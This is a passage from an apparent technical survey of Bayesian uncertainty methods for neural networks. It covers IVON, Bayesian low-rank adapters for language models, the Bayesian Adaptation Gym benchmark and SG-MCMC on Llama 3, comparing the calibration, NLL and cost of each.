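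IVON's mean weights, which make predictions in a single pass, give about two thirds of its improvement in NLL over SGD. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks gives most of the improvement in ECE, but the comparison does not include temperature scaling. Averaging mattered more on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, where the mean weights had a higher NLL than SGD (1.284 against 1.083) and the averaged predictions had a lower one (0.912).

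On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network trained once with IVON had an NLL of 0.219, compared with 0.288 for SGD and 0.198 for an ensemble of five SGD networks. Combining five IVON runs gave 0.179. Bayes by Backprop also uses an independent Gaussian for each weight but reached only 0.289, so its poor results came at least partly from the optimisation.

IVON also trained three sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on about 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Perplexity was 17.9 with IVON and 18.1 with AdamW for the model with 125 million weights, 14.1 and 14.5 for 355 million, and 12.6 and 13.0 for 773 million. These gains amount to about 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. Averaging sampled networks lowered perplexity further only with more than eight samples. IVON took 23% longer than AdamW on the smallest model and 19% longer on the middle one. AdamW used settings from earlier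 work, while IVON's came from a search on a smaller model, so a fully tuned AdamW with 20% more training might close the gap.

The fitted widths also depend on the starting value of $h$, which the user chooses. On CIFAR-10, a starting value of 0.5 gave an ECE of 0.007, but 0.1 gave 0.039 and 5 gave 0.033. At 0.001 the network did no better than guessing. With 50,000 images, a starting value of 0.001 gives each weight an initial standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.006 for a starting value of 0.5. The learned variances were still informative. On ImageNet, a formula that uses them to estimate the loss on left-out training examples closely followed the loss on unseen test images. The same estimate computed from AdamW's statistics fell towards zero, like the training loss.

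IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use. None of the four comparisons of language-model adapters described below includes IVON, so they do not show how it compares with later methods.

### Adapters

Few users train a language model from scratch. They take a pretrained model and fine-tune it on perhaps a few thousand examples, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns and learns a correction to it:

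$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb R^{n\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb R^{r\times d}.$$

The correction has $r(n+d)$ parameters instead of $nd$. For a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix and rank $r=8$, that is 57,344 instead of 12.8 million. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) adapted Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, using 3.77 million trainable parameters. Ten such adapters take about 150 megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for ten copies of the whole model.

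Fine-tuning on little data also tends to make a model overconfident. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned on 640 examples from WinoGrande, a test in which the model picks which of two words fills a gap in a sentence. With ordinary LoRA, the model was right 78.9% of the time, but its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 1.94, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always giving each answer a probability of one half.

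These tests turn a language model into a classifier. The prompt lists the possible answers, and the evaluator takes the model's next-token probabilities for the answer labels and rescales them to sum to one. If the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, its confidence in A is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Accuracy, ECE and NLL then mean the same as for an image classifier.

### Where each method puts the randomness

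Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to a trained adapter in 2024. They used Kronecker factors, compressed them further to save memory, and predicted with a linearised network. Linearising matters because an adapter is a product of two matrices, like the earlier network with output $w_1w_2$, where Gaussian draws overshot the curve of good solutions.

BLoB, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is Bayes by Backprop for adapters. It learns a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$, and a single value for every entry of $B$. For Qwen2.5-7B, this adds 1.6 million parameters. ScalaBL, the method of Samplawski and colleagues, adds only 912. It puts $r$ random numbers between the two matrices and keeps $A$ and $B$ themselves fixed after training:

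$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A,\qquad s_j\sim N(\mu_j,\sigma_j^2).$$

Each adapted layer needs 8 means and 8 variances, and the model has 57 such layers.

In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) borrowed an idea from sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise a large random object by a few variables. For each of the LoRA factors $A$ and $B$, they put a distribution on a 9-by-9 matrix $U$ and generate the larger matrix as $T_rUT_c$ plus noise. They learn the matrices that determine $T_r$ and $T_c$ during training. A normalizing flow allows the distribution of $U$ to be non-Gaussian. If all the randomness shrinks to zero, the method reduces to an ordinary LoRA update.

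Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, replaced ScalaBL's random scales with random switches. Each switch $s_j$ is 1 with a learned probability and 0 otherwise, so each draw keeps some of the adapter's $r$ components and drops the rest, much like dropout with learned rates.

The table gives the extra parameters and the time relative to ordinary LoRA. The figures come from different base models and sample sizes, so they are only a rough guide.

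| Method | Random part | Extra parameters | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | $A$ and $B$, after training | none, but large curvature matrices | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| BLoB | $A$ | 1.6 million | 1.06 to 1.11 | about 10 (10 samples) |
| ScalaBL | $r$ scales per layer | 912 | – | like BLoB |
| Bayesian-LoRA | small matrices behind $A$ and $B$ | 0.42 million | 1.23 | 2.8 (4 samples) |
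| Rank masking | $r$ switches per layer | 520 | 0.60 to 0.72 | 6 to 8 (10 samples) |

Zhang and colleagues attribute their short training time to sparsity. But training uses soft switches that skip no multiplications, so the saving may come from the implementation.

ScalaBL and rank masking give almost all the adapter's weights a single value. Their random numbers can only strengthen or weaken directions the adapter has already learned, so the samples cannot differ in directions it never used. Sharma and colleagues proved that a few random weights can be enough in principle, but training may not find the right network.

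### Gains on multiple-choice questions

On the WinoGrande task, BLoB and ScalaBL both cut the NLL from 1.94 to 0.51, and they cut the ECE from 0.201 to 0.079 and 0.089 respectively. An ensemble of three adapters reached only 1.33 and 0.191. The differences shrank when Samplawski and colleagues moved to a model with 32 billion weights, where ordinary LoRA was better calibrated and the ensemble had the lowest ECE on four of six datasets. The Laplace method ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

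Lin and colleagues report that their method reduced ECE by 84%, from 0.308 to 0.049, for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on the same WinoGrande task. But its NLL was 0.79, worse than BLoB's 0.63 and the 0.69 of a model that always assigns probability one half. Across six datasets, it had the lowest ECE on two and the lowest NLL on four. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which lowers a model's confidence on its own, so some of the gain may not come from the distribution over weights.

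Zhang and colleagues compared rank masking, their method of random switches, with ten other methods on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Rank masking had the lowest ECE on five of six datasets, though BLoB was usually close behind. Predictions stayed competitive when they replaced each random switch with its average probability and made a single pass. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from training with noise, which limits overfitting, and less from averaging over sampled adapters. They did not include temperature scaling in the comparison.

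### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed ScalaBL, tested whether such gains persist in harder comparisons. It put nine methods into one framework, including BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB, Laplace, dropout, ensembles of ten adapters and temperature scaling. TFB takes a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount of noise that barely worsens its NLL on the training set. The base models were Qwen3 versions with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and others with 2 to 8 billion that also read images.

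They argue that fine-tuning adds little on the datasets used in earlier papers, so a method tested there mostly recalibrates the model's existing knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning an example model raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They added tasks where fine-tuning helps more. In one, the model is given a plotted curve and picks the matching equation out of four, and fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6%.

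The table shows results for the smallest model on two of the older science datasets.

| Method | OpenBookQA: ECE | NLL | ARC-Challenge: ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.209 | 1.213 | 0.363 | 3.964 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.175 | 1.063 | 0.245 | 2.526 |
| Laplace | 0.122 | 0.925 | 0.057 | 1.034 |
| TFB | 0.110 | 0.909 | 0.224 | 2.031 |
| ScalaBL | 0.046 | 0.785 | 0.122 | 1.015 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.056 | 0.782 | 0.084 | 1.060 |
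| BLoB | 0.052 | 0.741 | 0.045 | 0.902 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number on a few hundred held-out questions, removed most of the overconfidence. BLoB still did better, clearly so on ARC-Challenge, partly because it was also more accurate. With a model three times as large, both methods had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.506 on OpenBookQA.

More training data also removed the Bayesian methods' advantage over ordinary LoRA in uncertainty scores. On WinoGrande, the scores of all the methods converged as the training set grew from 160 to 10,234 examples. Bayes' rule predicts this, since a posterior narrows as data accumulate.

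The benchmark also tested the methods under distribution shift by adding noise to medical scans in a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace were much less certain of theirs. Temperature scaling was competitive again, even though it did badly on corrupted images in the 2019 benchmark.

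The clearest success was in choosing which examples to label. Each model started with 10 labelled plots from the curve-matching task and added 10 per round. Ordinary adapters chose the plots with the highest entropy, and the sampling methods chose those on which their samples disagreed most. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a lower NLL than the ordinary adapters, and ScalaBL did especially well. But averaging by itself lowers NLL on small training sets, so the result combines the effects of better choices and better calibration. Separating these effects would require a control with randomly chosen examples, like the one Foong and colleagues used.

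Samplawski and colleagues conclude that a user who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. They found Bayesian adapters most useful when the base model contains little information about the subject and training data are scarce. The Laplace method gave inconsistent results, and its memory use grew quickly with model size.

### Sampling part of Llama 3

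SG-MCMC has also been applied to language models. Duffield and colleagues fine-tuned only the last attention layer (218 million weights) of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. They trained on science textbooks, running ten SGHMC chains in parallel. They then had the models complete 100 scientific statements with the last word missing, first in English and then in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks.

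To tell the two languages apart, the experiment used either the entropy of the averaged prediction or only the part of it that measures disagreement between chains. The second is useful for text because a familiar sentence can have several good endings, which raises the total entropy even when all the chains agree.

| Model | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement | Loss on English statements |
|---|---|---|---|
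| Llama 3, no fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| SGD | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| Ten SGHMC chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

Averaging raised the figure from 0.80 to 0.90, and a better measure raised it to 0.95. The rise came with worse predictions on familiar text, where the loss was 0.2 nats higher and the perplexity therefore about 22% higher.

A single long chain did not improve detection, probably because it stayed near one solution. The ten separate runs therefore probably matter more than the injected noise, but the reported comparison does not include an ordinary ensemble of ten SGD runs to test this. Samoan is also an easy case, since a simple language detector would recognise it. The experiment does not test whether disagreement reveals false statements in English.

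### Confidence in free text

Free text has no fixed list of answers whose probabilities can be rescaled. A model splits its probability among different wordings of the same correct answer, such as "Paris", "It is Paris" and "the French capital". A researcher therefore has to decide whether to measure confidence in the next token, the exact string or the claim that it makes. Good calibration on tokens does not guarantee good calibration on claims, because most tokens in a sentence carry grammar and style.

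Token-level results are positive but modest. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, Lin and colleagues lowered the NLL per token from 1.75 to 1.66 by averaging two samples, and the ECE only from 0.0148 to 0.0141. The NLL fell more on worked solutions to mathematics problems. With a 14-billion-weight model, the NLL of the reasoning text was 2.17 with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.96 with temperature scaling and 0.51 with their method, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 49.8% to 51.1%. With a 30-billion-weight model that uses about 3 billion weights for each token, the NLL fell from 1.10 to 0.72 and accuracy barely changed.

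Zhang and colleagues tested whole answers, using trivia questions from TriviaQA. They generated a response from each of several sampled adapters and took the share of matching responses as the confidence:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LoRA, whose uncertainty depends on the input | 62.6% | 0.101 | 78.4% |
| TFB | 63.5% | 0.055 | 80.7% |
| BLoB | 64.4% | 0.045 | 81.9% |
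| Rank masking | 66.9% | 0.052 | 82.1% |

All of these methods can give a free-text answer a fairly informative confidence score. But every row uses a Bayesian adapter, so the table does not show whether weight uncertainty is responsible. An ordinary adapter can also produce varied answers by sampling each word from its predicted probabilities, and the share of matching answers can serve as its confidence. This is the natural baseline because generating ten answers this way takes about as much computation as generating one from each of ten sampled adapters.
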